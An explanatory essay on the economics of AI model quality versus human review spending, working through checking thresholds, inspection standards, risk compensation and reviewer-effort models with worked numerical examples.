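# Model quality and human oversight spending: when organizations trade one for the other

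## Better models and more checking as two ways to buy safety

An organization can reduce the harm from an AI model's mistakes by getting a better model, which makes fewer of them, or by paying people to check the model's work. Most organizations do some of both. For any such pair of inputs, economists ask whether having more of one makes the other more or less worth buying. For AI, the answer affects how many people will keep checking models as the models improve, and who gets hurt if too few do.

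Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, plans to replace some human checking with better models. It pays outside vendors to help find scams, illegal content and other violations on its apps. In March 2026 it announced that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI systems, once they consistently do better than its current methods, and would then rely less on the vendors. Meta reports that in early tests the new systems caught twice as much violating sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with an error rate more than 60% lower. Meta's experts will still train and evaluate the systems, and people will keep a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals from users whose accounts the company has disabled. The decision to cut vendor review ought to depend on how much harm each remaining reviewer would still prevent, which Meta's figures don't measure.

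### The production function

A safety production function is a formula for the level of safety that a mix of inputs produces. Here the inputs are model quality and human checking. The simplest version counts expected harm, so a lower number means more safety:

expected yearly harm = N × p × (1 − d) × L

The volume, N, is the number of cases the model handles in a year. The error rate, p, is the share of those cases that the model gets wrong, so a better model has a lower p. The detection rate, d, is the share of the model's errors that a human reviewer catches. The loss per error, L, is the total harm from an error that gets through, whoever bears it. The cost per check, c, is what the firm pays for a human to review one case. It is not part of the harm formula, but it determines how much the firm must spend to raise d.

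Suppose a firm's model handles 1 million cases a year and gets 2% of them wrong. Reviewers check every case, at $4 each, and catch 60% of the errors. Each error they miss does $500 of harm. The model makes 20,000 errors a year, and the 8,000 that reviewers miss do $4 million of harm. If the firm switches to a model with a 0.5% error rate, errors fall to 5,000, reviewers miss 2,000 of them, and the harm falls to $1 million.

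| Error rate (p) | Errors a year | Harm if d = 60% | Harm if d = 90% | Worth of one more percentage point of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20,000 | $4 million | $1 million | $100,000 |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | $1 million | $250,000 | $25,000 |

The firm could have reached the same $1 million by keeping the old model and raising detection from 60% to 90%. A better model and more checking are therefore two ways to buy safety, and a firm would compare their prices. As the last column shows, one extra percentage point of detection under the old model stops 200 errors and is worth $100,000 a year. Under the new model, it stops 50 errors and is worth $25,000. Equally good reviewers now prevent a quarter as much harm because the new model makes a quarter as many errors.

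Two inputs are substitutes when more of one lowers the value of adding the other, as here, and complements when it raises that value. The test is the sign of the cross-partial derivative, which measures how the payoff from a little more of one input changes as the other input grows. If safety is the negative of harm, the payoff from more detection is N × p × L. Differentiating that with respect to model quality, 1 − p, gives −N × L, which is negative, so the inputs are substitutes. In the example, each percentage point cut from the error rate lowers the value of a point of detection by $50,000, so the 1.5-point difference between the two models lowers it from $100,000 to $25,000.

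A firm with excellent reviewers also has less reason to pay for a better model. Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, an essay on why features of Japanese companies work well together and badly apart, note that complementarity is symmetric: if doing more of one activity raises the return to another, the reverse is also true. The same applies to substitutes. When reviewers catch 60% of errors, cutting the old model's error rate by one point saves $2 million a year. When they catch 90%, it saves $500,000.

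Milgrom and Roberts also warn that standard price theory uses the word "complements" differently, for inputs where a higher price for one lowers the use of the other. That definition concerns what firms buy rather than what the inputs do, so inputs can pass the test above and still not be complements in this sense. *Joint Optimization of Human Headcount and Stochastic AI Resource Capacity* (2026) models how a company splits its budget between people and AI. In the model, more reviewers let the company safely ship more AI output, so people and AI are complements in production, but they become substitutes at the margin once the AI budget fluctuates unpredictably. A firm that buys better AI and employs fewer reviewers may therefore only be responding to a budget limit, and its choice doesn't show that checking became less useful.

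### Backup reviewers and joint work

The negative sign comes from one assumption about how the work fits together: the reviewer is a backup. Harm happens only if the model errs and the reviewer then misses the error. Engineers call this a parallel system. USACE's *ETL 1110-2-560* (2001), a technical letter from the US Army Corps of Engineers, describes it as one that fails only when all of its components fail. If the model gets a case right with probability r1 and the reviewer catches an error with probability r2, then

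safety = 1 − (1 − r1)(1 − r2)

As in the running example, r1 = 98% and r2 = 60% give 99.2% safety, or 8,000 errors in a million cases. The cross-partial derivative of safety with respect to r1 and r2 is −1.

Many jobs have the other shape, in which both parts must work. Suppose a bank's model flags suspicious transfers and an investigator has to judge each flag and freeze the money. A fraud that the model doesn't flag never reaches the investigator, and a flag that the investigator dismisses does no good. Now

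safety = r1 × r2

and the cross-partial derivative is +1. Say there are 10,000 frauds a year at $500 each, the model flags 60% of them and investigators act correctly on 70% of those. The bank stops 42% of the fraud. One extra point of investigator accuracy stops 60 more frauds and is worth $30,000. If a better model flags 90%, the same point stops 90 frauds and is worth $45,000. Here the better model makes the people more worth paying for.

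The same people and the same software can fall under either formula. A hospital might use an AI tool that marks possible bleeding on head scans. If a radiologist reads every scan, the radiologist backs up the tool, and a better tool leaves less for the radiologist to catch. If the radiologist opens only the scans that the tool has marked, bleeding gets treated only when the tool marks it and the radiologist recognizes it. The way the hospital routes scans determines the sign, and the hospital can change the routing without changing the model. Meta's plan probably includes both arrangements, since a report to the police needs a system that finds the case and a person who judges it properly, while a reviewer who rechecks removed posts is a backup.

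Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes cases where reliability depends on the sum of everyone's effort, on the weakest effort, or on the best one. The last two are extreme versions of the shapes above. If only the best effort counts, a reviewer who is worse than the model adds nothing. If only the weakest effort counts, spending money to improve a model that already outperforms its reviewer is wasteful until the reviewer improves too.

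The backup formula also makes some simplifications that can overstate the benefit of a better model. It multiplies p by 1 − d, which assumes that the detection rate stays the same when the model changes, but some errors are easier to catch than others. Suppose that 15,000 of the old model's 20,000 errors were easy, with reviewers catching 70% of them, and 5,000 were hard, with reviewers catching 30%. The average is still 60%. If the new model eliminates exactly the easy errors, detection drops to 30%, and harm is $1.75 million rather than the $1 million the formula predicts, though this is still much less than with the old model.

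Reynolds (2026) makes this point more generally in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*. A benchmark can support a claim about a model, and a separate study can support a claim about human review, but together they may not support any claim about reviewed work, because the cases, the product or the conditions may differ between them. Even p alone can be very wrong. Reynolds cites vendors who advertised their legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented content); a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. *READY or Not* (2026), a framework for deciding when a company can rely on AI agents, addresses the problem by treating the success rate of human review as something to measure, or at least to state openly as an assumption.

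The formula also leaves out the reviewer's own mistakes. A reviewer who wrongly overturns one correct answer in a thousand would add about 980 errors a year under the old model, causing nearly $500,000 of harm. The harm would be slightly higher under the new model because there are more correct answers to overturn. This makes a better model and a backup reviewer even more like substitutes, because the benefit of review shrinks as the model improves but the harm from wrongly overturned answers doesn't.

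### What "oversight" refers to

So far d has stood for all human checking. Companies, regulators and researchers use "oversight" to mean at least four things: the number of staff, the share of cases they review, the time they spend on each case, and periodic audits. One of these can increase while another decreases.

In the running example, suppose $4 pays for six minutes of a reviewer's time at $40 an hour. A million checks then take 100,000 hours, a year's work for about 63 people at 1,600 hours each. If volume doubles and the firm keeps its 63 reviewers, they have to skip half the cases or give each one three minutes. Skipping half at random cuts detection across all cases from 60% to 30%. Halving the time might reduce detection a lot or very little, depending on the task, and the effect can't be judged from headcount.

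Audits, by contrast, are useful because the firm learns what p is (and d, if the auditor also looks at what reviewers missed) and can retrain the model or change the review. An auditor who draws 1,000 cases at random would find about 20 errors under the old model and about five under the new one, and fixing those few saves almost nothing. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar line. It defines human oversight as deliberate activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, in which people monitor the system and intervene when needed. It separates real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one patient's report, from systemic oversight, where someone watches performance across many cases, and from compliance oversight, which enforces rules and contracts. A firm can sensibly cut real-time oversight while spending more on systemic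 oversight, and a count of "oversight staff" would not distinguish the two.

Some checking doesn't show up in staff numbers. In *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, Trattner (2026) asked three Norwegian news organizations, two of which help fund the research center Trattner directs, what it costs to check AI output. None had a measured figure. At the regional daily Bergens Tidende, AI writes a short version of each finished story. The reporter checks it in anywhere from a few seconds to a couple of minutes, and an editor's review adds a minute or two. The same editor estimates that writing the short version by hand takes three to five minutes, and that about one AI version in ten needs a fix, usually for clumsy grammar or a missed main point. The paper therefore reviews every AI version without needing separate reviewers. In the notation used here, p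 is high, L is low for most errors, and c is small because the person checking already knows the story.

Oversight spending is the money paid to people who check, monitor or audit a model in use. It can be measured as a total or per case, which is the total divided by the number of cases, N. If the firm in the example doubles its volume to 2 million cases and cuts its spending from $4 a case to $3, spending per case falls by a quarter while total spending rises from $4 million to $6 million. People could therefore describe this firm as checking either less or more, depending on which measure they use.

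### The "safety tax" and earlier models

Earlier research that applied production functions to AI safety mostly studied developers, the companies that build models, rather than operators, the organizations that use them and decide whether to check the output. The best-known idea in this work is the safety tax, or alignment tax, which is the extra cost of an AI system that does what people want compared with an equally capable one that doesn't. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, counts both money and lost performance as part of that cost. The tax can range from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe system, to a level where making the system safe destroys all of its usefulness.

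Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, turned the idea into a formula. In their model, developers race to build a powerful AI. Each buys computing power and splits it between safety (X) and performance (Y):

performance = B × Y^β

safety = A × X^α × performance^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the spending is, and α and β measure how fast each output grows with computing power. Safety is the probability that the developer doesn't cause a disaster. θ is the size of the tax. If θ is positive, more capable systems are harder to make safe. If it is negative, capability helps, as it might with self-driving cars that nobody would buy unless they were safe.

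Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer quadruples both kinds of spending, which doubles performance. The odds of safety improve by about 41% if θ is 0.5, but fall by half if θ is 2. This is why Jensen and colleagues find that, among identical developers, more expensive computing power makes a disaster less likely only when θ is greater than α/β. A positive θ also makes the cross-partial derivative negative, so a more capable system lowers the return on safety spending, just as a better model lowers the return on a backup reviewer. In the race, however, the return falls because safety has become harder to produce, whereas in the running example it falls because little harm is left to prevent.

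The *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, a forerunner of this model from the Centre for the Governance of AI, raises the related question of why a breakthrough that makes safety cheaper might leave deployed systems just as risky as before. One possible reason is risk compensation, which means taking less care because something else has become safer. Developers could spend the savings on improving performance.

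Newer economic models use the same approach with different inputs. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, divides a lab's computing power among capability research, safety research and paying customers, starting from shares of 50%, 5% and 45%, and asks whether computing power for extra safety work should come from capability research or from customers. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), both the AI model's provider and the firms downstream invest in safety by collecting data for safety training, and their costs grow with the number of accidents. None of these production functions includes a person who checks the output, so they can't show whether that person becomes less useful as the AI model improves.

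### Where the disagreement lies

People can accept this arithmetic and still disagree about what a firm should do when p falls. One position is that the firm should check less. As the model improves, each review by a backup prevents less harm, and below some error rate, the checking threshold, a review costs more than it saves. On this view, a firm that stops checking below the threshold is being sensible, because the money can do more good elsewhere.

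Critics of that position mostly grant that the inputs are substitutes but object to how firms act on it. A firm weighs the part of L that it pays itself, and customers or strangers may bear the rest, so it can stop checking when more checks would still save people more in total than they cost. Reviewers may also become less attentive when they rarely find anything. Employers usually can't see this happen, and d can fall while the review budget stays the same. Liability, insurance and legal requirements for human review could each correct some of these problems or make them worse.

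The opposing position is that better models call for more oversight. Its supporters can cite joint work, where the relationship is already positive, but their argument also applies elsewhere, because operators tend to give better models more cases and more important ones, so N and L rise as p falls. If the firm in the running example responded to its new model by sending it 4 million cases a year instead of 1 million, one more percentage point of detection would again be worth $100,000.

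## The case for checking less as models improve

If a firm gives a better model four times as many cases, catching errors becomes more valuable in total, but reviewing the cases also costs four times as much. The argument for checking less therefore starts from a single case. A review costs c and prevents, on average, p × d × L of harm. A firm that wants the lowest total cost, counting everyone's losses, should check a case only if

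p × d × L > c

Dividing both sides by d × L gives the checking threshold:

threshold = c / (d × L)

In the running example, the threshold error rate is $4 / (0.6 × $500), or 1.33%. With the old model, which gets 2% of cases wrong, the average review costs $4 and prevents $6 of harm, so the firm checks every case. With the new model, which gets 0.5% wrong, the average review prevents only $1.50 of harm, so the firm stops checking.

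The money spent checking the 0.5% model could also prevent more harm elsewhere. Under the old model, reviewers caught 12,000 errors a year for $4 million, or $333 per error. Under the new one, they would catch 3,000 for the same money, so the firm would be paying $1,333 to prevent each $500 loss. Suppose the firm has a second product of the same size, where the model still errs 2% of the time and nobody checks. If the firm moved its reviewers there, they would catch 12,000 errors a year instead of 3,000. The firm could also spend the money on a better model, since without reviewers, each tenth of a percentage point off the error rate prevents $500,000 of harm a year.

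The threshold depends on the reviewers and the stakes as well as the price of a review. If reviewers caught 90% of errors, the threshold would fall to 0.89%. If they caught only 30%, it would rise to 2.67%, and checking would cost more than it saved even with the old model. If reviewers wrongly overturned one correct answer in a thousand, the threshold would rise to about 1.5%. If each error did $2,000 of harm instead of $500, it would drop to 0.33%, and the firm should keep checking the model with a 0.5% error rate. A firm that bears only part of L will set its threshold too high and stop checking too early.

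### Deming's rule and sampling standards

Manufacturers have long used the same calculation to decide whether to inspect parts from suppliers. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains the version in *Out of the Crisis*, a book by the statistician W. Edwards Deming. If inspecting one part costs k1 and repairing a finished product that contains a defective part costs k2, the cheapest policy is to inspect every part when the share of defective parts is above k1/k2 and none when it is below. This is the checking threshold with k1 as c, k2 as L and a detection rate of 100%. The price of a replacement part doesn't affect the threshold because the company has to replace a defective part either way.

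In one of Deming's examples, a television maker paid $0.30 to test each integrated circuit and $30 to repair a set with a bad one, so the break-even defect rate was 1%. Only 0.015% of the circuits were bad, but the company tested them all, wasting nearly $18 on each 60-circuit set. In another example, a department store paid $0.25 to check a transaction and $500 to fix a mistake later, so the break-even error rate was 0.05%. The actual rate was 0.1%, so the store was right to check every transaction.

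Deming's rule assumes that the company tests every finished product before it leaves and that a bad part always makes the product fail. The company therefore pays for every defect it didn't catch earlier, and no customer receives a broken television. An AI operator often has no final test, so an error that reviewers miss reaches the customer. The arithmetic still works if L includes the customer's loss, but unlike the television maker, the AI operator may not have to count the full cost of its mistakes.

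The rule also requires a stable defect rate. SPC for Excel warns that "no inspection" still means inspecting enough parts to know that the supplier's process is under control. For the firm with the 0.5% model, reviewing 1,000 random cases a month would cost $48,000 a year, about 1% of its old review budget, although a sample that small measures rare errors poorly. Without any sampling, the firm might not notice if a model update or a new kind of customer raised the error rate back above 1.33%.

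Industrial sampling standards have formal rules for this problem. Under the US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), known as MIL-STD-105E, inspectors take a sample from each batch and accept or reject the whole batch according to the number of defects. The standard covers services, records and administrative procedures as well as goods. Inspectors start at a normal level and can move to reduced inspection only if four conditions hold:

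- they have accepted at least the last ten batches under normal inspection
- the total number of defects in those samples is below a set limit
- production is steady
- reduced inspection is considered desirable

Inspectors return from reduced to normal inspection if they reject one batch or if production becomes irregular or delayed. If they reject two batches within five consecutive batches, they switch to tightened inspection until five batches in a row pass. If they reject five batches under tightened inspection, they stop accepting batches until the supplier has fixed the cause.

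Later standards kept this design. The civilian US standard, ANSI/ASQ Z1.4, has the same switching rules, according to SQC Online's *Switching Rules (MIL-STD-105E, Z1.4)*. The international standard requires a running score of at least 30 before inspectors can reduce their checks, and one rejected batch still ends the reduction, as SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* shows. Under *MIL-STD-1916*, a later military standard, five good batches no longer end tightened inspection unless someone has also corrected the cause of the defects.

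An AI operator could copy these rules by treating each week's cases as a batch and each model update as a break in steady production. It would need to keep some reviewers, because the standards let inspectors return to normal inspection after a single bad batch, and a firm that has dismissed all 63 of its reviewers can't do that within a week. The case for reducing review is therefore stronger than the case for eliminating it. The old military standard also wouldn't suit very good models, because the Department of Defense considered it unsuitable for defect rates in the parts per million.

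### When a better model raises harm

Suppose the firm cuts its model's error rate from 2% to 1.2% rather than to 0.5%. The new rate is still below the threshold, so the firm stops checking. Its total cost per case (review plus harm) falls from $8 to $6, but the harm rises from $4 to $6. Reviewers missed 8,000 of the old model's 20,000 errors a year. The new model makes 12,000 errors a year, and all of them get through.

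| Error rate (p) | Does the firm check? | Total cost per case | Harm per case | Harm per case if the firm always checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Yes | $8.00 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| 1.5% | Yes | $7.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| 1.2% | No | $6.00 | $6.00 | $2.40 |
| 0.8% | No | $4.00 | $4.00 | $1.60 |
| 0.5% | No | $2.50 | $2.50 | $1.00 |

Harm returns to its old level only when the error rate reaches 0.8%. By then the model has eliminated 60% of the original errors, the same share that reviewers used to catch. A firm that moves from 2% to 0.5% in one step skips the range where harm is above its old level, but a firm that improves its model gradually has to pass through it.

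Someone who cares only about total cost can defend dropping the reviewers at a 1.2% error rate. Keeping them would cost $4 per case and prevent $3.60 of harm, and L already includes every victim's loss. But the firm gains only 40 cents per case, and small mistakes in its estimates could wipe that out. If reviewers catch 70% of errors, review is worth its cost at any error rate above 1.14%, so the firm should have kept them. The harm also usually falls on people other than those who save the money.

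### Peltzman and risk compensation

Economists have argued about a similar pattern in road safety since 1975, when Sam Peltzman studied US rules that required seat belts, padded instrument panels and other safety features in cars. According to *Regulation* (2023), a chapter in a book on UCLA economists from the Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank, Peltzman found that the rules had not reduced road deaths. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists were killed. He tentatively attributed this to risk compensation, meaning that drivers who were less likely to die in a crash drove more "intensely".

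The firm in the example behaves like Peltzman's drivers, and the table shows how much of the safety gain it gives up when it stops checking. At an error rate of 1.2%, harm would have fallen by $1.60 per case if the firm had kept checking. Instead it rises by $2, so the offset is more than full. At 0.8%, harm is the same as before the model improved, so the offset is exactly full. At 0.5%, the offset is partial because harm still falls by $1.50, half the $3 reduction the firm would have achieved with checking.

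The dispute over Peltzman's result has mostly been about the size of the offset. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) cited other research in which seat belts and federal design standards substantially reduced occupant deaths. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting in time-series data, but the direct benefit of the safety devices seemed much larger. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting.

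Evidence from motor racing suggests a bigger response. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that in Formula One between 1963 and 1973, safety changes left the average number of driver casualties unchanged, a full offset. The Fraser Institute also cites Pope and Tollison's 2010 study of NASCAR, where a compulsory head-and-neck restraint almost eliminated serious driver injuries but led to more accidents per race. *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data* notes that most tests of road safety policies have found some offsetting, but they used aggregate data, which can't show how individual drivers responded.

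In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), Peltzman calls the original study "a primitive piece of work" and says that critics accept the basic theory but disagree about the magnitude. Garbacz's result is less favorable to the theory than Peltzman's account. Still, an AI operator is probably more like a racing driver than a commuter, because it knows what it spends on review and can work out how much it would save by cutting back. Road data can't show how large the operator's response would be.

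The size of the offset also depends on how finely the firm can adjust its checking. So far the firm has either paid $4 for a full review or nothing. Suppose instead that it chooses how long each review lasts, at the same $40 an hour, and that each minute catches about 15% of the errors the reviewer hasn't yet found. At a 2% error rate, the cheapest choice is about 5.5 minutes, which catches 60% of errors. At 1.2%, it is about 2.4 minutes, which catches a third. Reviewers then miss 8,000 of the 12,000 errors, the same number they miss at 2%. On these assumptions, harm stays at $4 per case as the error rate falls to 0.8%, where the review time reaches zero. The firm avoids the sudden rise in harm but gets no safety benefit from improving the model from 2% to 0.8%. With a different pattern of diminishing returns from review, the offset could be smaller or larger.

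### Abrupt changes in who does the work

In practice, the person who decides how much to check is often an employee. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI system and check the result, or give it to the AI without checking. The worker weighs the chance of success against the effort involved. If the worker delegates the task, and redoes it after catching an error, then in the notation used here

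chance of success = (1 − p) + p × d × w

where w is the chance that the worker gets the task right by hand. The detection rate, d, rises with the effort that the worker puts into checking, but each extra bit of effort adds less.

For any given level of checking, the worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of tasks delegated, so the worker does best by delegating either every task or none. A small change in ability can move a worker from one to the other. In Huang and colleagues' main illustration, the AI gets 65% of tasks right and the worker gets 75% right. Success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 units more to the employer. Delegating without checking lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points, which reduces the worker's expected benefit by 1.4 units. A worker who is bad at checking will do the tasks by hand if each takes slightly less than 1.4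 units of effort, and delegate them all if each takes slightly more. When the worker switches to delegating, the employer loses about 2.2 units per task, because it values success more than the worker does and gives the worker's effort only 30% weight.

A better AI system can make this worse. With the 65% system, a worker who is poor at checking and needs 1 unit of effort to do the task by hand does it by hand and succeeds 75% of the time. If the system improves to 70%, a worker who delegates loses only 0.7 units from the lower success rate and saves 1 unit of effort. The worker therefore hands over the task without checking it, and the success rate falls to 70%. As in the 1.2% example, results get worse when the model improves, but here the employer loses as well.

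In the model, a worker who switches from manual work to checked delegation immediately does a substantial amount of checking, but one who moves from unchecked to checked delegation starts at zero and checks gradually more as they get better at finding errors. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that grows faster as the worker delegates more tasks, some workers delegate only part of their work and the jumps become smoother. Good checkers still gain from AI, while some poor checkers do worse than before.

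Huang and colleagues also fit the model to records of one clinician reading chest X-rays. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 44.7% of 38 cases. The AI did so in 36.8%, and the clinician with AI help did so in 39.5% while spending about a third less time. In the fitted model, the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors and would have been better off working alone. An employer could estimate the model's inputs from its own records in the same way, but the sample is small and the exercise doesn't test whether workers really switch as the theory predicts.

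### The cost of the last gains in accuracy

The checking threshold takes the model's error rate as given, but lowering that rate also costs money. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that chooses how accurate an AI system to build and leaves the rest of the task to people. A more accurate system saves labor because it leaves less uncertainty for people to resolve. But each further gain in accuracy needs more data, more training or a larger model than the previous gain did. The firm stops when the next gain would cost more than it would save in wages. If it reaches that point before the system is as accurate as a person, people keep part of the work, which the paper calls partial automation.

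To estimate how fast the cost rises, Li and colleagues further trained an image-recognition model in 80 configurations and fitted a curve to the results. For a task with two possible answers, a small system replaces about 80% of the labor. Replacing 91% takes a system with four times the data, five times the training steps and twenty times the model size, which requires about a hundred times as much training computation. Harder tasks gain more from the same increase. With 500 possible answers, the share of labor replaced rises from 35% to 75%.

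They then combined the curve with US wage data and a survey of 3,778 people familiar with the relevant jobs, covering 420 visual tasks such as inspecting luggage on an X-ray screen. If each firm has to build its own system, automation makes economic sense for only 10.8% of the pay for the visual part of these tasks (8.4 percentage points from partial automation and 2.4 from full automation). Even if every firm shared the same systems, the savings would be less than 4% of all US pay, because most work isn't visual.

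Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the long-run outcome rather than a stage on the way to full automation. Their estimates support this much better when each firm builds its own system. When one system serves the whole economy, its cost is spread over so many users that full automation is the cheapest option for tasks that account for 95.8% of the pay for visual work. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already sell general-purpose models to many firms, which is closer to the shared case, though Li and colleagues note that services built for particular industries are mostly not yet available.

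The model also can't show whether harm rises when people leave. In it, human and AI work are perfect substitutes, and the finished task must be as accurate as a typical worker would make it. People therefore complete what the AI can't do, and the firm, unlike the one in the 1.2% example, never accepts worse results to save on wages.

Some firms might keep their reviewers even when a much better model is available, because the better model can cost more than it saves. The firm in the running example spends $4 million a year on reviewing its 2% model and still incurs $4 million of harm, for a total of $8 million. With the 0.5% model and no reviewers, the harm would be $2.5 million, so the firm could pay up to $5.5 million more a year for that model without being worse off. If building it costs more than that, the firm is better off keeping the old model and its 63 reviewers. A supplier that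 spreads the cost over many customers could sell the better model for less.

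## Why reviewers stop looking when a model is rarely wrong

The firm in the last section could choose its detection rate by setting the length of each review. In practice, a firm pays for a reviewer's time, and the reviewer decides how much attention to give each case. Employers usually can't see this attention, which is called reviewer effort, because someone who reads a case closely and agrees with the model leaves the same record as someone who clicks "approve" without reading.

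A better model also gives reviewers less to find. Each of the firm's 63 reviewers handles about 16,000 cases a year. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors finds about four a week with the 2% model and about one a week with the 0.5% model.

A firm can lose the benefit of a better model without changing its budget if reviewers pay less attention in response. Suppose the error rate falls from 2% to 1.5% and the detection rate falls from 60% to 45%. Reviewers now miss 8,250 errors a year instead of 8,000, so harm rises slightly, and the firm still spends $4 million on review. A 1.5% error rate was high enough to justify the cost of checking when reviewers caught 60% of errors, but when they catch 45%, the error rate must exceed 1.78%. A firm that discovered the drop in detection would therefore have reason to stop checking altogether.

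### Who decides, and who makes the effort

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, explain why effort might fall. In their model, a firm has to pick one of several projects without knowing at first what each is worth. It uses a worker and an AI system to find out:

1. The firm gives the final decision to either the AI or the worker.
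2. The worker chooses how much effort, e, to make. This is also the chance that the worker finds out what the projects are worth.
3. Whichever of the two doesn't have the final decision reports what it has found.
4. The other one picks a project.

The AI has probability E, its reliability, of learning what the projects are worth. If it does, it picks the one best for the firm. The worker picks a personal favorite, which is worth b to the worker but only a fraction α of the best project's value to the firm. If neither learns what the projects are worth, they pick a neutral project worth nothing to either side.

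When the AI has the final decision, the worker's findings matter only if the AI has failed, which happens with probability 1 − E. The worker therefore adds effort until the expected gain from a little more equals its cost:

(1 − E)b = g′(e)

Here g(e) is the cost of effort, and g′(e) is the added cost of slightly more effort, which rises with e. A more reliable AI makes the left side smaller, so the worker puts in less effort. Athey and colleagues compare this to falling asleep at the wheel, and Fabrizio Dell'Acqua later tested the idea on recruiters.

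In their simplest case, b is 1 and effort costs e²/2, so the worker's effort is exactly 1 − E. If the best project is worth 1 to the firm, the firm's expected payoff is

E + (1 − E)²α

When α is 0.8, a moderately reliable AI leaves the firm worse off than having no AI at all.

| AI reliability (E) | Worker's effort (e) | Firm's payoff | Firm's payoff if effort stayed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
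| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The payoff is lowest at a reliability of 0.375 and returns to its starting level only at 0.75. The dip disappears if α is 0.5 or less, because the firm then loses little when the worker puts in less effort. More generally, Athey and colleagues show that the firm always prefers a more reliable AI if the worker's aims differ enough from the firm's or if effort responds only weakly to the AI's reliability.

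A model that gets 98% of cases right may still pose this danger. In these formulas a failure only wastes an opportunity, but in practice an AI error that gets through can do far more harm than a correct answer does good. If each failure that the worker doesn't make up for cost the firm ten times the value of the best project, the AI would have to be about 98% reliable for the firm to do as well as it did without one.

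The firm can recover some of the worker's effort by giving the worker the final decision. The worker then gains from effort even when the AI succeeds, because the worker can choose a personal favorite over the AI's choice. The condition becomes (1 − βE)b = g′(e), where β is how much the worker values the AI's choice, as a fraction of the favorite's value. If β is 0.5 and the AI's reliability is 0.375, effort rises from 0.625 to about 0.81 and the firm's payoff rises from 0.69 to 0.72. At a reliability of 0.75, the firm does slightly better if the AI decides.

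Athey and colleagues describe four types of AI that a firm might choose, depending on who decides and whether the firm wants the best system available:

- **Replacement AI** makes the decisions, and the firm wants it to be as good as possible. This suits a firm that can get a nearly perfect system.
- **Augmentation AI** advises a person who decides, and improving it still helps the firm because the person's effort barely responds. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* (2020), an article from the university's institute for human-centered AI, gives the example of a system that ranks loan applications but doesn't approve them.
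- **Unreliable AI** makes the decisions, but the firm deliberately keeps it less reliable than it could be so that people continue to make an effort.
- **Antagonistic AI** advises a person who decides, and its recommendations are ones that the person dislikes. In Stanford HAI's example, a biased hiring manager reads every application in order to argue against an unbiased system's choices. The manager works harder but may still make biased decisions.

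The last two are hard to recommend for safety work, since an operator would have to explain to an injured customer why it passed over a better AI. They also follow from a restriction in the theoretical model, which leaves out pay, so the firm can influence the worker only by choosing the AI and who makes the decisions.

### When less attention does harm

Reviewers who check a better model less closely aren't necessarily doing anything wrong. In the last section's example with adjustable review times, the firm shortened its reviews as the model improved, and missed errors stayed at 8,000. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) derives the same pattern for a reviewer who counts the full cost of missed errors. If each minute of checking reduces the chance that an error remains unfound by the same proportion, the best checking time falls with the logarithm of the error rate. The share of cases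 with a missed error then stays constant until the model is good enough to leave unchecked.

This result depends on the reviewer knowing the error rate. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average and missing one wastes ten hours. Suppose a reviewer thinks the model errs a tenth as often as it does. If both the true and the believed rates are high enough to justify some checking, the reviewer spends about 12 fewer minutes checking each task but misses ten times as many errors, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes per task. A reviewer who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only about seven minutes per task.

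Lijo tested the effect on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs, each with nine figures, against company filings. When Lijo told the reviewer an error rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, instead of none. The experiment used one model with explicit costs in its instructions, so it doesn't show how people would behave.

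Human reviewers could easily make the same mistake, because they learn about the model mostly from the errors they catch. If a model errs 2% of the time and a reviewer catches 60% of its errors, the reviewer sees an error rate of 1.2%. If that makes the reviewer less careful, so that they catch only 30%, the rate they see falls to 0.6%, which seems to justify even less care.

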